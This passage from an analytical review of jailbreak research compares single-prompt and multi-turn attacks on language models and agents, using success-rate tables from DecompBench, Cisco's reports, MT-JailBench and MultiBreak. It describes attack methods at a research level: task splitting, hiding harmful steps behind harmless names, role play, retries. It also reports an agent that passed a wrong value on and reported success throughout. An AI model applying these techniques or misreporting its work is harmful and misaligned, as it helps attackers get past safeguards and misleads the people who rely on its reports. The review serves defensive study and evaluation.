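| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

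The third column counts a task if the agent refused any of its parts. Most failures on split tasks came from mistakes, such as misusing a service or entering the wrong values, rather than from refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. Their more frequent refusals explain only part of the gap. After reading the agents' transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the rest to overthinking.

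Splitting also made the tasks easier to complete, which the headline figures can obscure. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused relatively few tasks, whether whole or split. Of the tasks it did not refuse, it completed about 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were split. For this model, simpler instructions probably helped the attacker more than the drop in refusals did. GPT-5 mini attempted roughly 30 of the whole tasks and fully completed none.

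The researchers ran a control to show that an attacker would need a capable model. They gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been modified not to refuse. It refused none of the tasks, but it also completed none and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks.

This shows that the tasks weren't trivial, but the weak model never got the split versions, so we don't know how many of those it could have completed. Jones and colleagues ran that kind of control in their coding experiment, and the weak model achieved little on its own. In DecompBench, the nearest substitute is Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download and which completed 32.0% of the split tasks. Compared with that baseline, the attacker's completion rate was about 11 percentage points higher with Claude Opus 5 and about 36 points higher with GPT-5 mini.

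### The missing disguised request

In the one-prompt condition, DecompBench states the harmful task openly, without role play, refusal suppression or a search for better wording. The results therefore show that splitting a task defeats refusals that hold against a plain request, but not that it works better than a good single-prompt attack on the same task.

A disguised request might have worked much better than the plain one. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking model held five conversations with each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It succeeded in four of the 15, three times with its first message, which presented the request as academic work or a network test. Fifteen conversations are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that disguise alone can sometimes get past recent models.

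Even a single-prompt attack that removed every refusal might not have matched the split tasks, because the agent would still have had a long and difficult job to do. The six agents that refused most whole tasks fully completed almost none of those they attempted. A fair test would give both attackers the same number of calls and let the single-prompt attacker follow up when the agent gets stuck.

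The choice of tasks also favours splitting. Kothamasu and colleagues included only tasks that have natural parts and that no single action can complete. This is reasonable for a benchmark of decomposition, but we can infer little from a success rate of 48% or 68% about how often an arbitrary harmful goal could be split so easily. There may be no useful way to divide a request for a single forbidden sentence, such as one that names the murderer.

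### Splitting or hiding

MT-AgentRisk, the closest earlier benchmark, uses tasks that were not designed to be split. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 365 harmful agent tasks, mostly from existing tests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each as a series of messages, 3.2 on average. Unlike in DecompBench, all of a task's messages belong to one conversation, so the agent can see what it has already done.

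The average success rate across six models rose by 16 points. The rate rose from 44.7% to 71.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 25.5% to 39.7% on GPT-5.2, and from 76.2% to 84.9% on DeepSeek V3.2. The plain versions already succeeded far more often than DecompBench's did, which left less room for an increase.

Only 30.4% of the rewritten tasks split a goal into parts. The others keep the harmful instruction whole and hide it behind an extra step, such as a harmless name that a later message refers to. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hidden tasks succeeded 73.2% of the time and the split tasks 69.4%, a difference within the margin of error. These results don't suggest that splitting works better, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the rewriting model chose whichever method seemed to suit each task.

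DecompBench's subtasks use hiding methods that Kothamasu and colleagues adapted from MT-AgentRisk. They say they added the hiding because a subtask that names both the action and its target can look harmful on its own, and agents readily refuse it. The benchmark's results therefore measure splitting and hiding together. A version that split the tasks but stated every subtask openly would show how much each contributes.

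Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 32.6% on the plain tasks to 48.5% on the rewritten ones, a gain of about 16 points, compared with 68 on DecompBench. They suggest that their own subtasks in DecompBench hide the harm better. The refusal rates fit that explanation: GPT-5 mini refused 24.4% of the rewritten MT-AgentRisk tasks but only 5.7% of DecompBench's split tasks. But the two benchmarks also differ in how hard the whole tasks are and whether the agent remembers earlier steps.

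Some of the increase in MT-AgentRisk may come simply from having more messages. Li and colleagues tested this on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The success rate rose when they inserted unrelated harmless jobs between the original messages, and it rose more when they spread the task itself over additional messages.

Longer attacks don't always beat a strong model. In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026), an older multi-turn method called Chain of Attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, while a newer one succeeded on 65% and 84% of goals, respectively. On GPT-5, most of those successes were indirect. The model revealed harmful information in replies that were meant to be safe, without completing the forbidden request outright, much like the partial refusals in Liao and colleagues' experiment.

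Agents can also learn to recognize split tasks. Li and colleagues let each agent practise with its tools in a sealed test environment, record which sequences of actions had caused harm, and keep those notes in its context. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71.8% to 21.9%, and the agent refused none of 170 harmless tasks. The defence was weaker on other models; Gemini 3 Flash still completed 59.7% of the harmful tasks. It may also be less effective against an attacker who starts a new conversation for each part, because the agent then has no sequence to recognize.

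### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting a task requires the attacker to know much more about the subject than a single-prompt attack does, because in a single-prompt attack the model supplies both the plan and the answer. For example, someone who wants the ending of a detective novel can paste a role-play prompt from a website and ask for the murderer's name. To get the name by splitting the task, they have to know that the key to the study door matters, ask about it, and work out the answer from the replies.

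A split attack also has more places to fail. If the attacker needs $n$ answers and gets each one with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ answers}) = q^n$$

If an attacker asks six questions and each has a 95% chance of being answered, the chance of getting all six answers is about 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused at least one part of 16.6% of the tasks in DecompBench. By the same formula, a refusal rate of 3% per part would produce roughly that figure with six parts per task. If the attacker can reword a refused question and the second try also has a 95% chance of working, the overall chance of success rises from 74% to over 98%. DecompBench did not let the attacker reword anything, so it may understate the threat in this respect.

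Mistakes can be harder to repair than refusals because the attacker may not notice them. In one DecompBench run, the agent misread a reply, passed the wrong value to later steps and reported success throughout. Over half of GPT-5 mini's non-refusal failures began in the last third of the subtasks. A real attacker would have to check each result, which takes some understanding of the task.

Splitting a task adds a modest amount of computing time. Running one model through DecompBench took about 15 hours with whole tasks (roughly three and a half minutes each) and 36 hours with split ones (roughly eight and a half minutes each). Srivastav and Zhang's attack needed about a minute per goal on a single Apple computer. For most attackers, planning is probably a greater burden than computing time, since every new goal needs its own split, while a role-play prompt that works can be reused on a new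 goal by changing one line.

Language models can now do much of that planning. GPT-4o split all of DecompBench's tasks, even though it was shown the harmful goal, and Brown and colleagues used a model small enough to run on a home computer to do this. Human experts may still do it somewhat better. When Li and colleagues asked four professional red-teamers to split 100 tasks by hand, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 39% to 93%. On a different set of 100 tasks that a model had rewritten, it rose from 44% to 88%.

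An attacker who lacks facts about the target can't easily get them from a model. GPT-4o received a description of DecompBench's simulated company before splitting any tasks. An employee who wanted to misuse the company's own agent might already know most of that information, but an outsider would have to find it first, and those enquiries would give the company's monitoring more activity to detect.

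## Do single-prompt scores predict how a model holds up in conversation?

Single-prompt scores are a rough guide to how a model will hold up in conversation. They mostly separate weak models from strong ones, but help little in ranking the strong ones. The largest public comparison of closed models is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. It tested 15 models with the same 2,006 single prompts each, and with 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. It tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would add.

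The table gives the share of single prompts and the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded. "NR" means the model answered without reasoning first, and "R" means it reasoned first.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast NR | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast R | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.5 |
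| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.53% | about +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.36% | about +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% | about +10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% | about +3 |
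| GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% | about +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.2 |

Most of these rates appear in Conley and Chang's text or follow from the gaps they give. The single-prompt rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026). Three of the approximate rates come from Cisco's public leaderboard. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that its combined score is the average of the percentages of single prompts and multi-turn attacks that a model resisted. Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* quotes a combined score of 89.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The model resisted 87.82% of multi-turn attacks, so it must have resisted $2 \times 89.1 - 87.82 = 90.4\%$ of single prompts. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 fall within the Claude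 family's range of 2.19% to 3.64%.

### How far the two rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

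Across 15 models, the rank correlation between success rates for single-prompt and multi-turn attacks is between 0.48 and 0.51, depending on where Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 rank. For two models picked at random, the two tests agree on which is safer about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Gemini 3 Pro had the sixth-highest success rate for single prompts and the second-highest for multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest for single prompts but the lowest for multi-turn attacks.

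With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.5 runs from about 0 to 0.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent even though they come from just five companies. Removing a single model, Nova 2 Lite, raises the correlation to about 0.7.

Some of the disagreement is noise. Six models had multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. Another run could easily put them in a different order, so no test could predict that order well.

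### What a low single-prompt score predicts

All five Claude models did well in both tests. A buyer who chose one for its single-prompt score would also have got a model that resisted most multi-turn attacks, although its failure rate against them was four to six times its single-prompt rate.

Single-prompt attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against nine of the 15 models, and multi-turn attacks succeeded at most 25% of the time against each of those nine. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time against each of the other six except Nova 2 Lite. I chose the 10% threshold after seeing the results, so it may not separate other models as well.

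Among the nine stronger models, however, the correlation between the two tests is between 0 and 0.15. GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate was within the Claude range, but its multi-turn rate was well above that range. GPT-5.4 Mini failed on single prompts more than three times as often as GPT-5.4 but on multi-turn attacks only half as often, so the two tests rank these models in opposite order. Cisco concludes in its summary that single-prompt scores are "not a reliable proxy" for multi-turn ones. That is fair for choosing among the best models, but single-prompt scores did identify most of the weak ones.

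### The earlier test of open-weight models

In November 2025, Cisco published a similar comparison of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts drawn at random from a private collection. For the multi-turn attacks, they tried five strategies for each of 96 harmful goals. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, wrote the attacker's messages and judged the replies. The last two columns give the multi-turn success rates for two of the strategies.

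| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Role play | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 92.44% | 95.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 87.37% | 91.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 84.29% | 86.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 71.48% | 79.66% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 55.52% | 55.63% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 46.34% | 47.59% |
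| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 36.40% | 41.58% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 19.80% | 25.51% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.62, or 0.83 without Gemma. Single-prompt scores therefore predicted the order of these models somewhat better than the order of the closed models, but eight models are too few to be sure of the difference.

Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's small gap to Google's emphasis on safety. But this Gemma is by far the smallest of the eight models, with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It may instead have lost track of long conversations or written answers too poor to count as harmful. Including a larger Gemma in the same test would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

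Cisco describes the multi-turn rates as 2 to 10 times the single-prompt rates, but the table's figures give a range of 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. The average attack success rate for the open models rose from 13.1% to 64.2%. Cisco argues that this pattern "holds in closed ones". The rate did rise for most closed models, but their average rose only from about 19% to 27.5%, and the rate fell for the three Nova models. The two studies used different prompts, so the smaller increase doesn't show that closed models are better protected.

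### One setting that halved the rate

Grok 4.1 Fast provides the clearest comparison in the 2026 report because xAI offers the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, far more than chance could explain. The single-prompt rate fell only from 34.15% to 23.98%. Single-prompt scores alone would have shown that the model was safer with reasoning on, but would have understated by how much.

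Conley and Chang did not test why reasoning helped. A model that works through a request before answering may be more likely to notice where a conversation is heading. Conley and Chang call on developers to document how such settings affect safety, since a customer may turn reasoning off to save time or money without knowing that this weakens the safeguards. The result comes from one model, so the size of the effect could be very different in others, but it is enough to justify testing each setting a developer sells.

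### Which techniques worked

"Imposter AI" had the highest success rate of the single-prompt techniques, which Cisco calls procedures, at 37.50%. "Soft Paraphrase" followed at 29.21% and "System Prompts" at 27.69%. The report does not describe Imposter AI, though it mentions impersonation as an example of a procedure. Conley and Chang also grouped the procedures by broader mechanism. Attacks that manipulate the model's instructions, the group closest to instruction ignoring, had the highest rate at 23.68%. Hate speech was the subject with the highest rate, at 27.53%, followed by profanity at 26.46%.

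These rates mostly describe Amazon's models. Every model received the same number of prompts, so models that fail more often have more influence on the pooled rates. The three Nova models account for about 58% of the successful single prompts, and the five Claude models for about 5%. Imposter AI's 37.50% is therefore a poor guide to how well it works on Claude. The rate for profanity may also be high because some developers don't mind if a model swears on request.

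The five multi-turn strategies had more similar rates, from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role play. The other three were misdirection, reframing the request after a refusal, and information decomposition. Decomposition ranked below role play, but probably not by much. If the attackers used all five strategies equally often, the middle three must have averaged about 29% to produce the overall average of 27.5%. Because none of them exceeded 29.89%, decomposition's rate would not be much below 28%, which is within the margin of error of role play's rate.

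In the open-weight study, by contrast, decomposition did better than role play on all eight models, although its lead averaged less than 4 points and was only 0.1 points on Phi-4. Cisco's two studies therefore don't show a consistent advantage for either technique.

Cisco also tested decomposition in a form that is relatively easy to detect. According to Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026), the attacker spreads the parts of a request over the turns of one conversation, where the model can see them all. Cisco did not test decomposition across separate sessions.

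### Two tests with different questions

The gaps in the first table can't measure the effect of conversation alone, because Conley and Chang drew the single prompts and the multi-turn goals from separate collections, with different requests. If a publisher used single prompts to ask its chatbot for the murderer's name and conversations to ask for the unpublished last chapter, the results could differ because of the conversation or because of the secret requested. *MultiBreak* kept the harmful aims the same, and its results support the direction of most of Cisco's gaps but not their size.

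Comparing rankings is less sensitive to this problem, because a harder set of questions would raise or lower every model's rate. But two single-prompt tests that cover different subjects can still rank models differently, since one model may be weak on fraud and another on hate speech. In some subjects, the single-prompt benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared agreed with each other even less than Cisco's two tests do, so the different questions could account for much of the disagreement that Cisco attributes to conversation. To find out, Cisco would need to test the same goals both with single prompts and in conversation.

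Cisco also chose many of its prompts because they had high success rates, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. Success rates by subject ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, but most subjects had only five multi-turn attacks per model. Conley and Chang warn against reading these rates as estimates of how often such failures occur in real use.

### What Cisco counted as an attack

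The 6,986 multi-turn attacks took place in 1,456 "conversations", or about 4.8 attacks per conversation. An attack could be a single message or a complete attempt, but a complete attempt fits the numbers better. Cisco's leaderboard lists 96 kinds of multi-turn goal and five strategies, which makes 480 combinations, close to the 466 attacks per model. There are 97 conversations per model, or about one for each kind of goal. Each "conversation" is therefore probably a group of about five attempts at one goal, one with each strategy.

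On that reading, 11.16% is the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The share of goals that at least one strategy reached could be from about 11%, if the strategies all succeeded on the same goals, to about 55%, if each success was on a different goal. The gaps are also partly due to multi-turn attacks getting more attempts.

Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data without rechecking them. They don't say how many labels came from people and how many from automated judges. By contrast, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted only the successes that a panel of judges confirmed.

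False alarms matter most for models with the lowest rates. Suppose the judge caught every real success but also flagged 5% of failed attacks as successes. The true multi-turn rate would then be about 3% for Nova 2 Lite instead of 7.89%, and about 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 11.16%. Gemini 3 Pro's would fall only from 73% to 72%. Cisco's finding that some models are very weak in conversation is therefore better supported than its finding that every model fails a meaningful share of the time.

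### Finished products and Cisco's interests

The report covers models without added safeguards, so it cannot show how often the same attacks would work on a finished product. Amy Chang, co-author of both studies, told Help Net Security in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that added safeguards "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is plausible, but the report did not measure it. Sambamoorthy and colleagues note that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot turn off, so some of the leaderboard's results may reflect those filters as well as the models themselves.

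Cisco has a commercial reason to emphasize how weak unprotected models are. In its summary of the 2026 report, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and says that the findings are meant to inform products such as its own AI Defense. Cisco also has ties to Anthropic, one of the developers it tested. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced that AI Defense would use an Anthropic model. The announcement came more than five months after the report in which Claude models did well, and nothing suggests that it influenced the results.

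In later FAR.AI tests, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Claude and GPT were again much harder to break than Grok and Gemini.

### Three proposals for reporting

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish success rates for each multi-turn strategy with every release. They argue that a single average hides important differences, because within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 points apart. But that gap doesn't show that strategy matters. The models' overall rates are 80 points apart, so the gap within each strategy would also be 80 points if every model had the same rate for all five. The relevant evidence is how much each model's rate varies between strategies, which in the open-weight study ranged from 4 points for GLM-4.5-Air to 15 for DeepSeek V3.1. Publishing the breakdown would take little effort and might reveal an unusual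 weakness, but these data give only modest support for requiring it.

They would also hold back a new release if its success rate rose by more than 3 points on any of the three worst procedures or content types. They chose 3 points because the largest margin of error on a model's single-prompt rate was 2.11 points. But that margin is for the full set of 2,006 prompts. Cisco's leaderboard lists 55 procedures, so an even split would give each about 36 prompts. One extra success would then raise a procedure's rate by 2.8 points, so two would stop the release, and that would often happen by chance. The rule also ranks content types by how often attacks succeed, not by how much damage they could do, so it could stop a release over profanity and allow one despite a rise in help with weapons.

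Their remaining proposal is a manual review for any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This would flag GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose single-prompt scores look much better than their multi-turn ones. It would also flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but not a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. The 15-point threshold is arbitrary because the size of the gap depends on how hard the two sets of questions are. A separate limit on each rate would be more useful to a buyer.

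The data best support publishing single-prompt and multi-turn results side by side, the simpler practice behind all three proposals. Developers have started to do this for some subjects. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.4 includes conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. If developers also used the same goals in both tests, readers could tell how much of any gap between the scores comes from the conversation and how much from differences in the questions.

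## How much of the difference comes from the conversation itself?

Suppose the publisher's chatbot names the murderer in 5% of single-message tests and 25% of ten-message conversations. The earlier questions may have made the last one look harmless. But the conversation also gives the chatbot ten chances to reveal the name, and gives the judge ten replies that it could wrongly mark as revealing it. Published results suggest that context, extra tries and judging errors all raise multi-turn success rates, by amounts that vary widely between attacks and models.

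### How many retries would close the gap

Cisco's results for closed models give an idea of how much extra tries could explain. If $p$ is a model's single-prompt success rate and $m$ is its multi-turn rate, the formula for repeated tries gives the number of independent single prompts that would produce $m$:

$$K = \frac{\ln(1-m)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Tries needed |
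|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 0.4 |

About five tries would be enough to close the gap for Claude Opus 4.5, seven for Gemini 3 Pro and ten for GPT-5.4. Gemini's gap is more than twice as large as GPT-5.4's in percentage points, but it would take fewer tries to close because Gemini's safeguards fail much more often on each try. Extra tries can't lower a success rate, so something else must explain Nova Micro's result.

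Many multi-turn attacks last five to ten messages, so by this arithmetic retries could account for most of the gaps. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its automated attacker succeeds 35% of the time with one message and 86% over five turns, and credits the improvement to the attacker's gradual adaptation. But if each attempt had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time without any adaptation.

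Real tries are rarely independent, though. In *MultiBreak*, researchers sent scripted conversations from older datasets to GPT-4.1-mini up to ten times each, with Llama Guard as the judge. In one dataset, 1.9% of the conversations succeeded on the first try and 4.4% within ten, whereas independent tries would have given about 17%. For the conversations that Scale AI's testers had written, the rate rose from 40.2% to 55.7%, instead of the predicted 99% or more. The chance of success evidently varies too much from script to script for these predictions to hold.

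The curve that Feng and colleagues fitted to repeated attacks allows for this unevenness. For a given average success rate, its exponent $b$ is smaller when the successes come from fewer goals. At $b = 0.4$, a value they use in a simulation, an attacker would need about 14 tries to match GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate, and at $b = 0.1$, about 50. Cisco's published rates don't show which value fits.

The calculation also assumes that both rates cover the same goals, but Cisco's two tests used different ones. It counts every message in a conversation as a try, although the opening messages often ask for nothing forbidden. The figures of five, seven and ten therefore make retries a plausible explanation, but they don't measure how much retries contributed.

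### Five attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, a benchmark that directly measures the effects of budget and judging. They tested five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 HarmBench goals. Under the generous budget, each attack kept its original settings and was allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model per goal. The limited budget allowed 10 exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts.

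They also counted successes twice, once using the judge that came with each attack and once requiring three automated judges to agree. The table shows the share of goals each attack reached on GPT-5.

| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
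| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack's successes fell from 129 goals to 18 under two controls, a smaller budget and confirmation by three judges. The size of each control's effect depends on which is applied first. Cutting the budget first lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points, and adding the judges then lowers it by another 35. If the judges are added first, they lower it by 60 points, and the budget cut lowers it by about 10. The proportional effects vary less with the order. The smaller budget preserved a little over half of the successes under either way of judging, and the three judges confirmed about a quarter under either budget.

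Crescendo's success rate hardly changed, but its rank rose from last to second. Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its successes to the stricter judging, while ActorBreaker lost more to the smaller budget. So readers can't apply one standard correction to published multi-turn rates. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* had recorded no successes for Chain of Attack on GPT-5, which is more consistent with 11.3% than with 81.1%.

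The strictest figures may be somewhat too low. Requiring three judges to agree will reject some real successes. The attacks had also used a more lenient judge while they ran. Chain of Attack keeps trying until its own judge reports a success, so if that judge is wrong, the attack can stop before reaching a goal it might otherwise have reached. Small differences in the table are also unreliable. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did 5 points better with the smaller budget, probably by chance.

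Some of the attacks' advantage remained after both controls. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that write each message after reading the previous reply, ranked in the top two on all four models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of Crescendo with parts from the other attacks, its method of writing messages made the most difference. This is indirect evidence that reading the replies helps.

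All five attacks use conversations, however, and MT-JailBench has no single-prompt condition. It shows that budget and judging can explain most of the difference between two multi-turn attacks, but it can't show how much they contribute to the difference between a conversation and a single prompt.

### The same goals in both forms

*MultiBreak* compares conversations with single prompts that pursue the same harmful aims. It contains 10,389 multi-turn prompts for 2,665 distinct aims. Each is a fixed script of two to six messages, so the attacker does not react to the replies. The researchers used ADV-LLM, a trained single-prompt attacker, to write the single prompts, and tried each form once. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage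 points.

The comparison favoured the conversations. The researchers generated scripts, tested them on several models and kept those that worked, but they did not select the single prompts this way. ADV-LLM's success varies widely between models. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-prompt rates also exaggerates the improvement, because some of those rates will have been low by chance.

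The judges were another source of error. In a sample that people checked, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from a small DeepSeek model but none of those from GPT-4.1-mini. A second judge, a GPT model, agreed with people on only 13.4% of the DeepSeek model's replies. *MultiBreak* is good evidence that scripted conversations can get past these models' safeguards, but the size of the gap it reports between conversations and single prompts depends heavily on which single prompts it used.

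Sending the same words in one message and in several gives a closer comparison. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* did this in 2024 with harmful requests disguised by a simple word code, and labelled the replies by hand. Across eight models, the requests succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent whole and 24.1% when split, a difference that could easily be chance in 382 comparisons.

The average hid differences between models. Of the requests that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, 41.7% worked only when split and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-3.5, none worked only when split and 33.3% worked only when whole, perhaps because GPT-3.5 often failed to understand the code, especially in pieces. Ingebretsen, one of the lead authors, said this matters for safety cases, the arguments developers make that a system is safe, because a model that resists an attack in one form may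 not resist it in the other.

The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the researchers ran each request only once in each form. Suppose each request has a 20% chance of working on every run. Among requests that work at least once in two identical runs, 89% will work only once, purely by chance. The imbalance between 41.7% and 8.3% is more informative than their total, but those percentages could come from as few as five requests against one. Cisco's larger samples support the same conclusion more strongly, despite their different questions.

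The format of an attack also affected filters. The NeMo Guardrails filter, with GPT-4 as its underlying model, let through 51.8% of attacks sent in a single prompt and none of those split across turns. But it also blocked 96.1% of harmless conversations split the same way, so the format itself seems to have triggered the blocking.

### Conversations turned into single prompts

Ha and colleagues took the 537 successful conversations that Scale AI had published and combined the tester's messages from each into a single structured prompt, leaving out the model's replies. They made three versions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4o.

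| Model | Original conversation | The three rewrites, one at a time | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

Their largest reported gain, 17.5 points on GPT-4o, compares the best of three single-prompt rewrites with one run of the original conversation. That gives the single prompts three tries, the same advantage that multi-turn attacks usually have. Taken one at a time, the rewrites beat the original in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in six, with an average gain of less than 2 points. The rewrites also drew fewer replies with the highest harm score in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the conversations may have produced more harmful answers even where they did not succeed more often.

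So on these 2024 models, a finished attack worked about as well in one message as in several. But the testers may have needed the conversations to find out what to put in that message. For example, a reader who learns from the publisher's chatbot that the will matters to the plot can then put that fact in a single message, but probably couldn't have started with it.

An automated search like that of Nasr and colleagues might have found equally good single prompts. Ha and colleagues did not compare the resources needed for such a search with those needed for the original conversations, so their result shows that strong single prompts exist but not how easily an attacker could find them.

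### Similar numbers of calls

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested single-prompt and multi-turn methods on the same goals, with the same judge and roughly similar numbers of calls to the model under attack. The table shows the best method of each kind on 159 HarmBench goals. "Trained" refers to an attacker that learned multi-turn attacks by practising against other models.

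| Model under attack | Single prompts | Multi-turn, untrained | Multi-turn, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1% | 64.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 38.4% | 84.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.8% | 40.9% | 83.6% |

On the first two models, the best single-prompt method did slightly better than the best untrained multi-turn one. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, all three single-prompt methods stayed below 4%, while two of the four untrained multi-turn methods passed 35%. Neither the judge nor the number of calls can easily explain a difference that large. But Crescendo reached only 10.7% on the same model, so holding a conversation was not enough by itself.

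The trained attacker's lead is harder to interpret. The attacker had practised on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, and the judge in this test had also scored its practice attacks. It still did best when He and colleagues used two other judges, so it had not merely learned to fool the first one. They would have had to train a single-prompt attacker in the same way to find out how much of the lead came from conversation and how much from practice.

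*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trained an attacker that could send one message or several. One model controls tools such as email and banking, and a smaller attacking model without tools tries to get it to take a forbidden action. Software checks whether the action took place, which removes the problem of lenient judging. On very difficult tasks it had not trained on, the attacker succeeded 67.0% of the time, against a baseline of 1.7%. Although it could hold a conversation, it mostly settled on short, instruction-like messages and made little use of gradual persuasion. Training can therefore make an attacker much stronger without teaching it to exploit a long conversation.

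This attacker trained only against Qwen2.5 32B, and gradual persuasion may matter more against other models. In He and colleagues' results, the untrained multi-turn methods did no better than single prompts on a Qwen model but far better on GPT-OSS 20B, so testing only one of these models would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### What the earlier messages contribute

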